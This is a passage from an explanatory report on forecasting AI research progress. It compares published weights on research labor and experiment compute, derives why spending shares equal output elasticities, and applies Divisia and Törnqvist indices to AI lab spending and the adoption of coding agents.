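Kwa then tested how the median date changes with each parameter while the others vary at random. Slower automation and a larger β, which makes ideas harder to find, delay the date most. Labor's share has only a modest effect, which Kwa attributes to both inputs growing quickly. Automation raises labor, and the model assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029.

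A single year shows how this works. Suppose the human staff doubles while AI goes from doing 40% of tasks to doing 60%. Labor per remaining task then rises 2 × 0.6/0.4, or three times, which is close to the growth in compute. With exponents that sum to 0.9, the first two factors of the equation, which together make up research input, change as follows:

| Labor's share of the exponents | Labor up 3 times, compute up 2.6 times | Labor up 3 times, compute fixed |
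|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.40 times | 1.13 times |
| 0.35 | 2.47 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.55 | 2.54 times | 1.72 times |

The last row lies outside Kwa's range, yet its result hardly changes if compute also grows. But with compute fixed, research input rises by 13% in one case and 72% in another. Kwa's test therefore doesn't justify ignoring the weight in a forecast where AI takes over research while the stock of chips stays constant.

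### The published weights

Some forecasts leave out one of the inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses experiment compute alone, which sets the labor weight to zero. It does so because compute may be the main bottleneck and because this simplifies the link between compute growth and the length of the tasks AI can do. Chan and colleagues use labor alone to calculate whether AI progress would accelerate.

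| Source | Weight on compute | Weight on labor | How they got it | What counts as labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 1 | 0 | Assumption, partly for simplicity | Nothing |
| METR | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.12 to 0.35 | Educated guesses | Human labor per task that AI can't do |
| *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* | 0.5 | 0.5 | Assumption | Cognitive labor |
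| Redwood Research | 0.45 (0.3 to 0.7) | 0.55 (0.3 to 0.7) | Greenblatt's judgment | Speed of the whole staff, without AI help |
| Greenblatt's earlier guess | 0.40 | 0.60 | Thought experiment about ten times less compute | Speed of the existing staff |
| Chan and colleagues | 0 | 1 | Assumption, for simplicity | Effective number of AI researchers |

METR's weights in this table are shares of a sum that can be less than one. None of the numbers in the table comes from fitting a function to data on AI research.

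METR's and Redwood's labor weights differ partly because they define labor differently. METR's α includes the diminishing returns to adding people, and Redwood's 0.55 doesn't. Suppose again that doubling the staff raises speed 1.41-fold. Redwood's exponent of 0.55 on speed then becomes 0.275 on headcount, while its exponent on compute stays at 0.45. Labor's share of the total is 0.275/0.725, or 38%, just above the top of METR's range. The sum of the exponents, 0.725, is a little below METR's range for the sum, so the two still don't quite agree. But they are much closer than the original weights suggest, which were 0.55 for Redwood and 0.12 to 0.35 for METR.

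### The dispute over extremes

The AI Futures Model treats labor and compute as slight complements, with a median ρ of −0.15, although the plausible range for ρ includes zero, which is the Cobb-Douglas case. When Kwa asked one of the model's developers why they hadn't used Cobb-Douglas, the developer said it implausibly gives infinite progress when compute goes to infinity and labor stays constant.

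In the METR note, Kwa answers that this may not be so implausible. Kwa thinks that with infinite compute, developers could reach superintelligence in days to weeks, a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times. After that, they might take months to develop algorithms that would take humans billions of years with today's compute. This shows that the speedup could be enormous, but not that it has no limit, because people would still need some time to decide what to run and to read the results.

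Kwa's stronger reply is that the ratio of effective labor to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 during the period the model covers. In simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, the ratio hardly changes. It changes most in the fastest simulations, where labor outgrows compute, so the relevant extreme is a high ratio of labor to compute rather than the low ratio in the objection.

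How much protection this offers depends on which end of that range applies. The following table holds compute fixed and compares Cobb-Douglas with a CES function, which allows a ceiling, using equal weights and the AI Futures Model's median ρ:

| Rise in labor | Rise in R, Cobb-Douglas | Rise in R, CES with ρ = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.8 times |
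| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 46 times |

At 10 times, the choice of function makes little difference. At 100 times, the Cobb-Douglas forecast is about 50% higher than the other, a notable difference but still small compared with the other uncertainties. At a million times, the two forecasts differ greatly.

The ratio could go well beyond 100 after the date that Kwa's model is meant to predict. Going from 40% to 99% automation multiplies the human labor available for each remaining task by 60, and going from 40% to 99.9999%, where Kwa stops the simulations, multiplies it by 600,000. This isn't an error in the note, because Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast progress goes afterwards. It would be an error to use the same aggregate for the period after automation.

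Ord defends a related kind of model, in which AI software efficiency reaches infinity by a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, but argues that such a model can still be useful if it fits well over a finite range. Chan and colleagues are more worried about how well models fit over that range, because economists have checked models of research mainly against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. In the limit, these models imply that infinite labor brings infinite progress in finite time, which can't be right, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

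Both points apply to Cobb-Douglas, and together they are a reason to state a range, as Greenblatt does with the limit of 30 times. Within that range, the weights are a bigger problem than the missing ceiling. With compute fixed, 30 times the labor multiplies research input by 5.5 under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights and by 4.4 under the CES function above. Under Cobb-Douglas, raising labor's weight from 0.3 to 0.7 raises that multiple from 2.8 to 10.8.

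## Using spending shares as weights

Forecasters can estimate the weights from a laboratory's budget instead of guessing them. A manager with another million dollars to spend on research has to judge whether researchers or chips would add more. If managers judge well and can buy what they want, compute's share of the budget equals γ, the elasticity of research input with respect to compute.

### Why cost shares equal elasticities

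Cunningham and colleagues give the proof for any number of inputs. With two inputs, the laboratory chooses L and K to reach some target level of research input, R̄, as cheaply as possible:

minimize w·L + p·K, subject to F(L, K) = R̄

**First-order conditions.** Write F_L for the research input that one more unit of labor adds, and F_K for what one more unit of compute adds. At the cheapest mix,

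w = μ·F_L and p = μ·F_K

Here μ is the cost of one more unit of research input. This cost must be the same whether the laboratory adds labor or compute, since otherwise it could save money by shifting its budget between them.

**Shares.** Multiplying the first condition by L and the second by K gives w·L = μ·F_L·L and p·K = μ·F_K·K. Compute's share of spending is the second amount divided by the sum of both, and μ cancels:

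S_K = F_K·K / (F_L·L + F_K·K)

The elasticity of R with respect to compute, ε_K, is F_K·K/R, and the one for labor is F_L·L/R. Dividing the top and bottom by R therefore gives

S_K = ε_K / (ε_L + ε_K)

**Euler's theorem.** Constant returns to scale means that multiplying both inputs by any number t multiplies research input by t, so F(tL, tK) = t·F(L, K). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t to 1 gives

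F_L·L + F_K·K = R

Dividing by R shows that the two elasticities sum to one. Hence S_K = ε_K, and γ is compute's share of spending.

The proof uses constant returns only in its last step. Without that assumption, the spending shares still give the ratio of the two elasticities, which nobody can observe directly. The proof also works for any smooth function F, not just Cobb-Douglas.

In the running example, 1% more compute costs $2 million and raises R by 0.67%, so raising R by 1% through compute alone costs $3 million. 1% more labor costs $1 million and raises R by 0.33%, so raising R by 1% through labor alone also costs $3 million.

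The other assumptions do more of the work:

- The laboratory tries to get its research as cheaply as possible, and it knows what more of each input would add.
- It can buy as much of either input as it wants, at a price that doesn't depend on how much it buys.
- It can adjust both inputs within the period.
- The spending pays only for research input in that period, not for products or for later research.
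- The accounts record the full cost of each input.

The list of inputs should also be complete. Laboratories also buy data, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of that spending. If the laboratory in the running example also spent $50 million on data, compute's share would fall from 0.67 to 0.57. Labor's share would fall in proportion, so compute's share would still be twice labor's.

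### What laboratories spend

The most cited figures are for OpenAI in 2024, when it reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. These give a compute share of 1/1.7, or 0.59, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used as the bottom of their range. They got the top of the range, about 0.75, by counting only research staff, adding stock compensation and using a broader definition of research spending. Their central estimate was the average of the two, 0.67.

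The $1 billion reflects OpenAI's accounting, which spreads the cost of research compute over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024. The $2 billion is a better match for the salaries, which also cover one year, because OpenAI rented these chips and used them that year.

OpenAI also reported $3 billion of "training" compute, and outsiders don't know how it separated training from research. Final training runs took only about a tenth of the combined $5 billion, so much of the training compute must have gone to experiments and other development work. The table shows the spending share under each definition. The last column includes pay in stock, using Whitfill and Wu's assumption that salary makes up 40% of total pay, which raises labor spending to $1.75 billion.

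| Research compute at OpenAI, 2024 | Amount | Compute share, salaries only | Compute share, all pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute as spread over several years | $1.0 billion | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Research compute used that year | $2.0 billion | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| All R&D compute except final runs | $4.5 billion | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| All R&D compute | $5.0 billion | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The third row is closest to experiment compute, K, although it also includes synthetic data and unreleased models. The share in its last column is still calculated as if all the company's staff were researchers. If half of the pay went to research staff, the share would be 0.84. So a figure between 0.7 and 0.85 seems more defensible for OpenAI than 0.59. The data are weak, though, because they come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, when the last quarter's figures were still projections.

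The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish better data when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI extracted their spending on R&D compute and staff, including stock-based pay. The last column below excludes final training runs, using Denain and Wu's estimates, which cover slightly different months.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute share | Without final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
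| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The staff figures again cover all employees. Counting only half of them as research staff would raise both compute shares in the last column to about 0.82. Z.ai's compute figure leaves out hardware it owns, so its true compute share is probably a bit higher. Uncertainty about the final runs matters less. Denain and Wu's estimate for MiniMax's final runs falls from 22.6% of R&D compute to 12.2% if they leave out its video models, but this raises the compute share only from 0.70 to 0.72.

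For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI lists $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.9 billion for everything except compute, but does not list staff spending separately. Even if all $2.9 billion had paid for research labor, compute's share would be 0.59, or 0.56 if a tenth of the compute went to final training runs rather than experiments. The dollar figures come from press reports of Anthropic's projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

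The figures for 2026 are larger but less useful, because they all include the cost of serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's expense nearly quadrupled to that amount from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic then spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

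OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025, summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, show total costs of $34 billion. Epoch AI projected about $9 billion for R&D compute that year. If all the remaining money had gone to research labor, compute's share would be 0.26, a lower bound that is too low to be useful.

Two mistakes are easy to make with these data. The first is to use the 90% of R&D compute that doesn't go to final runs as the weight on experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this figure is a share of compute, whereas the weight is a share of all research spending. The second is to count the compute that runs AI researchers as experiment compute. If $30 million of the running example's $200 million ran coding agents, that money would count as labor, and the weight on experiment compute would fall from 0.67 to 0.57.

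### How much the choice of share matters

Ho and Whitfill used the share to estimate the returns to research, r, from OpenAI's growth after the launch of ChatGPT. They used annual growth rates, in log terms, of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. The table repeats the calculation for different shares. "Response to labor alone" is r multiplied by labor's weight. Under Cobb-Douglas, if experiment compute stays fixed and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency, progress accelerates only if this response is above 1.

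| Compute share | r | Response to labor alone | Rise in R from ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.6 times |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.8 times |
| 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.3 times |

The share hardly affects r, but it strongly affects the forecast. The response to labor alone falls by more than two thirds from the top row to the bottom, and it is well below 1 in every row. Someone who expects acceleration with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to reject the growth rates, the functional form or the use of spending shares.

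### A mismatch of about nine times

One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's study rejected the spending shares, guessing that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the research output from twice the researchers but only 1.18 times from twice the chips. Those guesses imply exponents of log2(1.5), or 0.58, for labor and log2(1.18), or 0.24, for compute, so labor's exponent is about 2.5 times compute's.

A cost-minimizing laboratory with these exponents would spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter thought that Anthropic's ratio was about 0.28, roughly nine times lower. The guessed exponents imply a compute weight of 0.29, while the spending estimate implies 0.78. The commenter took this mismatch as a sign that at least one of the method's assumptions fails badly.

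One of the study's authors replied that the best available data were OpenAI's $700 million for labor and $1 billion for research compute, a ratio of 0.7, which reduces the mismatch to a factor of 3.5. But the $1 billion is the narrowest measure of research compute. Using the $4.5 billion figure, which excludes only final training runs, the mismatch is a factor of about 16, or about 6 after adding pay in shares.

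The author also accepted the broader point that costs may not rise in proportion to quantities. Growing a staff very quickly is expensive, large chip orders may earn discounts, and both effects may change over time.

The commenter's guesses may also be wrong. Laboratories pay for people, not speed, so Greenblatt's split should be converted from speed to headcount, as in the comparison with METR. This gives exponents of 0.275 for labor and 0.45 for compute. Their ratio is 0.61, close to the author's 0.7, so the mismatch nearly disappears. Two informed guesses about the same kind of company therefore differ by a factor of four, which is nearly two thirds of the nine-fold gap on a log scale.

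### What the next unit really costs

To see how far the failed assumptions could account for the rest, replace each price in the first-order conditions with the full cost of one more unit. Call these costs w\* and p\*. Then

γ/(1 − γ) = (p\*·K)/(w\*·L)

When both equal the market prices, this is the ordinary ratio of spending, which is 2 in the running example.

**Hiring limits.** Good researchers are scarce, and new ones take up experienced colleagues' time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, at least half the staff have been there for less than a year. Suppose a researcher is paid $1 million, and recruiting and training them takes another $1 million of colleagues' time. Then w\* is twice the wage, the ratio falls from 2 to 1, and γ falls from 0.67 to 0.50. w\* also exceeds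 the wage when a company has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person.

**Chip shortages** push the other way. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes a company that had to buy compute at short notice, at a cost equal to about half of its compute spending for the quarter. Suppose the running example's laboratory gets half of its chip-hours at $2 under an old contract and half at $3 on short notice. Its $200 million buys 80 million hours, but the next hour costs $3. At that price, its compute is worth $240 million, and γ is 0.71. If it can't get more chips at any price, p\* could be much higher, and the accounts wouldn't show by how much.

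A bulk discount can make the next chip cheaper than the average one, which lowers γ. The commenter also mentioned Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, because compute that comes with such a partnership may not have a market price.

**Equity pay.** If a company's accounts leave out shares and salary is 40% of total pay, the recorded labor bill is too small by a factor of 2.5. The company's hiring decision depended on what it thought the shares were worth when it granted them. Using the current share price would overcorrect, because some AI companies have since become hundreds of times more valuable.

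**Stockpiling.** Laboratories sign compute contracts years ahead. Rijo reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of compute commitments, more than twenty times its annual compute spending at the third-quarter rate. This year's share should exclude such commitments because the chips haven't been used for research yet. It should also exclude payments for capacity that sits idle in case it becomes useful later. Axios notes that part of the cloud companies' investment goes to data center leases and power contracts for future capacity. Stockpiling is a bigger problem for companies that build data centers than for those that rent chips by the hour.

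**Future products and future research.** Some compute counted as R&D is used to adapt existing models for customers, so it partly buys revenue. Some of it helps later research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as automating its own research, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A laboratory with that plan might run experiments that this year's progress alone would not justify. If $40 million of the compute in the running example is for future products or later research, compute's share of spending on current research is 160/260, or 0.62. But some researchers also do this future-oriented work, and excluding their pay would raise the share again.

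Multiplying illustrative corrections of 2 for hiring costs, 2.5 for missing equity and 1.25 for compute meant for later, then dividing by 1.2 for the shortage, gives about 5.2. That would reduce a nine-fold mismatch to less than twofold, though the equity correction applies only if the commenter's 0.28 left out equity. A few ordinary frictions and a moderately wrong guess about the exponents would be enough to explain the mismatch, even if managers are making sensible decisions.

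### What the shares show about beliefs

Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are useful even if laboratories don't find the cheapest mix of inputs. A company that misjudges how much each input adds still buys according to its beliefs, so the share measures the company's belief about the elasticity rather than the elasticity itself.

This is a reasonable defense against the charge that managers make mistakes, because managers can see which projects are short of chips and which are short of people, and outsiders mostly can't. If Anthropic's managers shared the commenter's view of researchers and chips, and could hire freely, they would want to spend about 71% of the research budget on staff. In the 2025 estimates, staff account for no more than about 41%, even if every non-compute dollar is counted as research pay. So the managers either disagree with the commenter or can't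 hire as they would like.

The argument is less help against the second possibility. A laboratory that can't find enough good researchers may believe that labor deserves half the weight and still spend only a quarter of its money on it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the share as a revealed-preference bound, but its direction depends on which input the laboratory wanted more of:

- If only hiring is limited, labor's share is a lower bound on the weight that managers give labor.
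- If only chips are scarce, compute's share is a lower bound on the weight they give compute.
- If both are scarce, the share isn't a bound on either.

The last case probably describes 2026 best. The split between labor and compute spending also varies within a company. R&D World quotes Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning at Nvidia, as saying that compute costs the team far more than employees do. Other teams may have a different split, and a company-wide share averages over them.

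Laboratories can also all be wrong in the same direction, because they compete for the same staff, read the same papers and watch one another's purchases. Similar spending shares at several companies are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

### A share describes only the present mix

An elasticity is a slope at one point, so the running example's share describes only small changes from the laboratory's current staff and chips. It doesn't determine what ten times the labor would do. Three functions can agree exactly on today's share and give very different answers:

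| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Rise in R from 1% more labor | Rise in R from ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.33% | 1.43 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.33% | 2.15 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 0.33% | 2.96 times |

In the first row, labor's elasticity falls from 0.33 to about 0.05 as labor rises tenfold, because the extra researchers have too few chips to test their ideas. Economists can't distinguish this laboratory from the other two by looking at today's budget, so they try to tell them apart by examining how spending responds when prices change.

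Labor's share of spending is also specific to the kind of labor the laboratory buys. It measures what another researcher adds after subtracting the time people lose to coordination and duplicated work, so it already includes any crowding penalty on labor. If AI makes existing researchers faster, the share may understate the benefit.

The problem is smaller for past growth, because a forecaster can use a new share each year. The shares may well have changed. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, though this includes spending on serving customers. If the laboratory in the running example quadrupled its compute budget in a year while its labor bill rose 2.5 times, compute's share would rise from 0.67 to 0.76.

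## Growth indices with changing shares: Divisia and Törnqvist

If compute's share of research spending rises from 0.67 to 0.76 in a year, a forecaster measuring that year's growth in research input has to decide which share to use as the weight. Economists faced the same problem with consumer prices, because households change what they buy. They addressed it by letting the weights change with spending.

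### The Divisia index

In the 1920s, the French economist François Divisia proposed an index whose weights change continuously. For AI research, its growth rate at time t is

g_R(t) = s_L(t)·g_L(t) + s_K(t)·g_K(t)

Here s_L and s_K are the shares of research spending that go to labor and experiment compute at that moment. Growth over a longer period is the sum of the growth at every instant:

ln(R₁/R₀) = ∫ [s_L(t)·g_L(t) + s_K(t)·g_K(t)] dt

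If a laboratory minimizes costs and has constant returns to scale, its spending shares equal its output elasticities for any smooth production function, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a function or a value of σ. If compute becomes less useful as the laboratory uses more of it, managers spend a smaller share of the budget on it, and its weight in the index falls.

The Divisia index is a standard tool in economics. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting*, measures an economy's productivity growth as the growth of a Divisia index of final demand minus the growth of a Divisia index of primary inputs. AI forecasters divide output growth by input growth instead of subtracting, because r, the returns to research, is a ratio of growth rates.

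### The Törnqvist index

Nobody observes a laboratory's spending at every instant. At best, outsiders have a figure for each year. Leo Törnqvist published a formula for this situation in 1936, in an article on the Bank of Finland's consumption price index. Takagi (1982), in *New Index Formula of L. Tornqvist*, worked from a copy of the original article and describes the formula as growing out of Divisia's index. It compares two dates and weights each input's growth by the average of its shares at those dates:

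ln(R₁/R₀) = ½(s_L0 + s_L1)·ln(L₁/L₀) + ½(s_K0 + s_K1)·ln(K₁/K₀)

Suppose compute grows by 1.3 log points in a year (a factor of 3.7) and labor by 0.85 (a factor of 2.3), while compute's share of spending rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The last column of the table assumes that software efficiency grew by 1.1 log points and that this pace is typical.

| Weights | Compute share | Growth in R | Rise in R | r |
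|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares at the start | 0.50 | 1.08 | 2.9 times | 1.02 |
| Törnqvist | 0.625 | 1.13 | 3.1 times | 0.97 |
| Shares at the end | 0.75 | 1.19 | 3.3 times | 0.93 |

The first and last rows differ by the change in compute's share times the gap between the two growth rates, or 0.25 × 0.45 ≈ 0.11. The choice of date therefore matters only if the shares moved a lot and one input grew much faster than the other. If compute's share goes from 0.67 to 0.76 while compute quadruples and labor grows by a factor of 2.5 at constant prices, the difference is less than 0.05.

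The Törnqvist result can still differ from the Divisia result if the shares did not move steadily. Suppose compute's share in quarterly accounts was 0.50, 0.68, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.75, so most of the change came early. Applying the formula to each quarter and adding the results, which economists call chaining, gives 1.16 instead of 1.13.

### Why averaging the shares works

Let x stand for ln(K/L), the log of compute per unit of labor. Since the two shares sum to one, the Divisia formula becomes

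g_R = g_L + s_K·(g_K − g_L)

The bracket is the growth rate of K/L. Over a whole period, then,

ln(R₁/R₀) = ln(L₁/L₀) + ∫ s_K dx

The integral is the area under a curve that plots compute's share against x. The Törnqvist formula replaces this curve with a straight line between its two ends, so it is exact whenever the share really does follow a straight line. This happens with the translog function, which for two inputs and constant returns is

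ln R = constant + ln L + a·x + ½·b·x²

The elasticity with respect to compute is the derivative with respect to x, so s_K = a + b·x. If b is zero, the share is constant and the function is Cobb-Douglas.

Diewert (1976), in *Exact and superlative index numbers*, proved the result for any number of inputs. The result is useful because the translog function is flexible: it can match the slopes and curvature of any smooth function at a chosen point. The Törnqvist index is therefore a good approximation near that point even if the true function isn't translog. Diewert called indices with this property superlative. According to an IMF manual on price indexes, the main superlative indices approximate one another so closely that the choice among them generally matters little.

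Hartwick (2020) argues that the theorem holds only if the linear terms of the translog function are zero. The derivation above doesn't need that restriction. With constant returns, the linear coefficient a raises or lowers compute's share by the same amount at both dates, and the average of the two shares includes that amount.

A harder problem is that the production function may change. In the worked example, the ratio of compute spending to labor spending rises from 1 to 3, while the ratio of quantities rises by a factor of only 1.57, so the price of compute relative to labor must have risen by a factor of 1.9. If the production function had not changed, a cost-minimizing laboratory would have responded by using less compute per researcher, but this one uses more. Either its research came to need more compute, or its managers couldn't buy the mix they wanted.

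If the research production function changed between the two periods, input growth can reasonably be measured with either the old function or the new one. Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, show that for translog functions the Törnqvist input index equals the mean of these two measures. In the notation above, this result allows a to change but not b. It is a good reason to prefer the Törnqvist index to fixed shares from either period, but it doesn't apply if hiring limits or chip shortages kept the shares from matching the elasticities.

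### When the route matters

A chained index can show growth even when a laboratory's inputs end up where they started. Suppose a laboratory doubles its compute during a chip shortage, when compute is 0.75 of spending, and later returns to the original amount when compute is 0.50 of spending. Its staff never changes. The first step adds 0.75 × 0.69 to the log of the index, where 0.69 is the natural log of 2, and the second subtracts 0.50 × 0.69, so the index ends up 19% higher. A direct comparison of the first and last dates correctly shows no change.

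In *Divisia index numbers*, Hulten (1973) worked out when the index doesn't depend on the route the inputs take. An aggregate of the inputs has to exist and have constant returns to scale, and prices have to match what each input adds. With two inputs, these conditions mean that compute's share depends only on the ratio of compute to labor. The laboratory above doesn't meet them, because its compute share differs between two moments when that ratio is the same.

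AI laboratories probably violate these conditions often, because prices change with shortages and contracts, and research methods change as well. Frequent data still help when the shares follow a clear trend. When the shares mostly fluctuate, or when each figure is a rough estimate from a press report, a direct comparison of two well-measured years is probably safer.

### How fast research input has grown

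Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI uses the same growth rates as the worked example, with a fixed compute share of 0.67:

g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = g_A/g_R = 1.1/1.15 ≈ 0.96

Using labor alone would give 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. Letting compute's share move from 0.50 to 0.75 gives 0.97, so including compute matters far more than tracking changes in its share. Their 0.67 is also an average, but across two definitions of research spending rather than two dates.

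Two other problems affect r more than the weights do. One is that Ho and Whitfill calculated the growth of compute from OpenAI's yearly spending on it. If each dollar also bought 45% more computing every year, as Epoch AI estimates for chips from 2023 to 2025, compute grew by 1.67, research input grew by 1.40, and r is 0.79.

The other is that OpenAI benefits from research it doesn't pay for, such as published academic work. A spending share gives this input a weight of zero. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than the laboratories' have, which would make the true r higher. For example, if outside research made up a third of the input and grew by 0.4 a year, total input would grow by 0.90 and r would be 1.22. The two corrections change r in opposite directions, and each is larger than the whole spread in the worked example.

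Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures research input by labor alone. Input grows by 0.86 a year and the cost of running AI at a given level of performance improves by 0.92, so the ratio of improvement to input growth is 1.07. Tadepalli leaves AI labor out of the denominator because AI supplied only a small share of research input over the period. That is a reasonable argument for omitting AI labor, but it doesn't apply to experiment compute, which took most of the money. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model omits experiment compute and calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

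Replacing 0.86 with Ho and Whitfill's 1.15 would reduce the ratio to 0.80. Input growth in Tadepalli's simulations ranges from 0.64 to 1.15, so the weighted estimate is at the top of that range.

Cunningham and colleagues include three inputs in their September 2026 calibration: human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. In this notation, their index is

g_R = s_L·g_L + s_K·g_K + s_inf·g_inf

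In their figures, staff, experiment compute and software efficiency all triple each year. Because the third input's share is unknown and probably still low, they set g_R to ln 3 (about 1.10) as well, which makes r exactly 1. They add that their figure for software progress dates from 2024, before coding agents mattered much.

For the first two inputs, not knowing the shares makes little difference to the result. In the cited estimates, staff grows by a factor of two to three a year and the total stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. If compute's share is between 0.50 and 0.85, g_R is between 0.94 and 1.18, and r is between 0.93 and 1.16. The numerator of r, the growth rate of software efficiency, is much less certain. Another cited estimate has software efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1.

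The assumption about the third input matters for their forecast. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, raised research input by at least 15%. This threshold is proportional to g_R. If research input had been growing by 1.5 a year because of coding agents, and software progress had been the same, the threshold would be 21%. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% per point.

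### An input that starts near zero

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement from July, reports the 100-fold rise over six months in the share of research compute that runs coding models for OpenAI's own staff. Internal use of agents, counted in tokens, grew about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI notes that these figures don't measure research progress on their own.

A 100-fold rise is 4.6 log points, many times the growth of any other input, so the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to that input. OpenAI didn't publish the share's level. It must have started at 1% or less, since it can't end above 100%, but it could have started at 0.5% or 0.001%. For an input that starts at zero, the log growth rate is infinite and the Törnqvist formula gives no answer.

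To see how the methods behave, suppose the laboratory in the running example increases the share of its $200 million of research compute spent on agents from 0.1% to 10%. Agent spending rises from $0.2 million to $20 million a year, and spending on experiments falls by the same amount. Staff, prices and the total budget stay constant, and the use of agents grows at a steady rate for six months.

| Method | Contribution of agents | Contribution of experiments | Change in R |
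|---|---|---|---|
| Shares at the start | 0.003 | −0.070 | −6% |
| Shares at the end | 0.307 | −0.063 | +28% |
| Törnqvist, two dates | 0.155 | −0.066 | +9% |
| Törnqvist, chained monthly | 0.069 | −0.066 | +0.3% |
| Divisia | 0.066 | −0.066 | 0% |

The Divisia result must be zero, because growth in real input equals growth in spending minus growth in input prices, and neither changed. The two-date Törnqvist index is wrong by 9% because it weights the whole 100-fold rise in agent use by 3.4%, the average of agents' budget shares at the two dates. But agents took less than 1% of the budget for the first three months, when their use grew tenfold. Using monthly data removes nearly all of the error.

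A change of zero may seem too low for a laboratory that has just adopted coding agents, partly because the index measures agents in chip-hours rather than in the work they do. If better models tripled the work that agents did per chip-hour over the six months, the price of that work fell, and the index should include the gain. But this adds only about 1.6%, since agents were a tiny part of the budget for most of the period.

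The other part is harder to fix. The first tasks that researchers hand to agents may be worth far more than they cost, and an index that starts after the agents arrive doesn't count this benefit. Economists call this problem new good bias, and *The Early History of Price Index Research* (1988) discusses it. A standard remedy is to start from the price at which the laboratory would have bought no agents, but nobody has observed that price for coding agents.

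A forecaster can estimate the missing benefit with a CES function, though this requires choosing σ after all. If agents take 6.7% of the budget, as at the end of the example, having them available raises what the budget can achieve by about 7% if σ is 2 and by less than 2% if σ is 5. The method fails if σ is 1 or less, because the function then implies that the laboratory could have done no research without agents.

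Agents are no longer a negligible expense. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. The average is therefore at least $940 per person a day, or $235,000 over 250 working days. In the running example, where a researcher costs $1 million on average, that would be about 8% of the research budget.

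The same input looks very different by other measures. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. If an agent's day counted the same as a person's, labor would have more than doubled over the summer. But at $940 a day, 3.1 agent-workdays cost about a quarter as much as one human workday in the running example. The Divisia and Törnqvist indices weight by cost, so they would count the agents as a much smaller addition. It is uncertain whether cost is a good guide to what the agents contribute while their use is changing this fast.

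### Why these indices can't forecast a large change

For past growth, the spending shares at both dates are data. For a forecast, the later share is unknown, and it depends on σ.

This hardly matters when the changes are small. If the laboratory in the running example increases labor by 20% and adds no compute, research input rises by 5.9% if σ is 0.5 and by 6.5% if σ is 2. Using today's shares gives 6.3%.

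If labor increases tenfold and compute stays the same, the later share determines the result. The table uses the three production functions that match the laboratory's present budget.

| σ | Labor's share today | Labor's share afterwards | Rise in R, Törnqvist | Rise in R, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 1.55 times | 1.43 times |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.15 times | 2.15 times |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 2.97 times | 2.96 times |

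A forecaster who knew the later share would get close to the right answer without knowing σ. But no laboratory has yet run with ten times the labor on the same chips, so nobody has observed that share. Extending the recent trend in spending is no substitute, because compute and staff have been growing together. Past shares therefore contain little evidence about what would happen if AI suddenly supplied most of the labor while the number of chips stayed the same.

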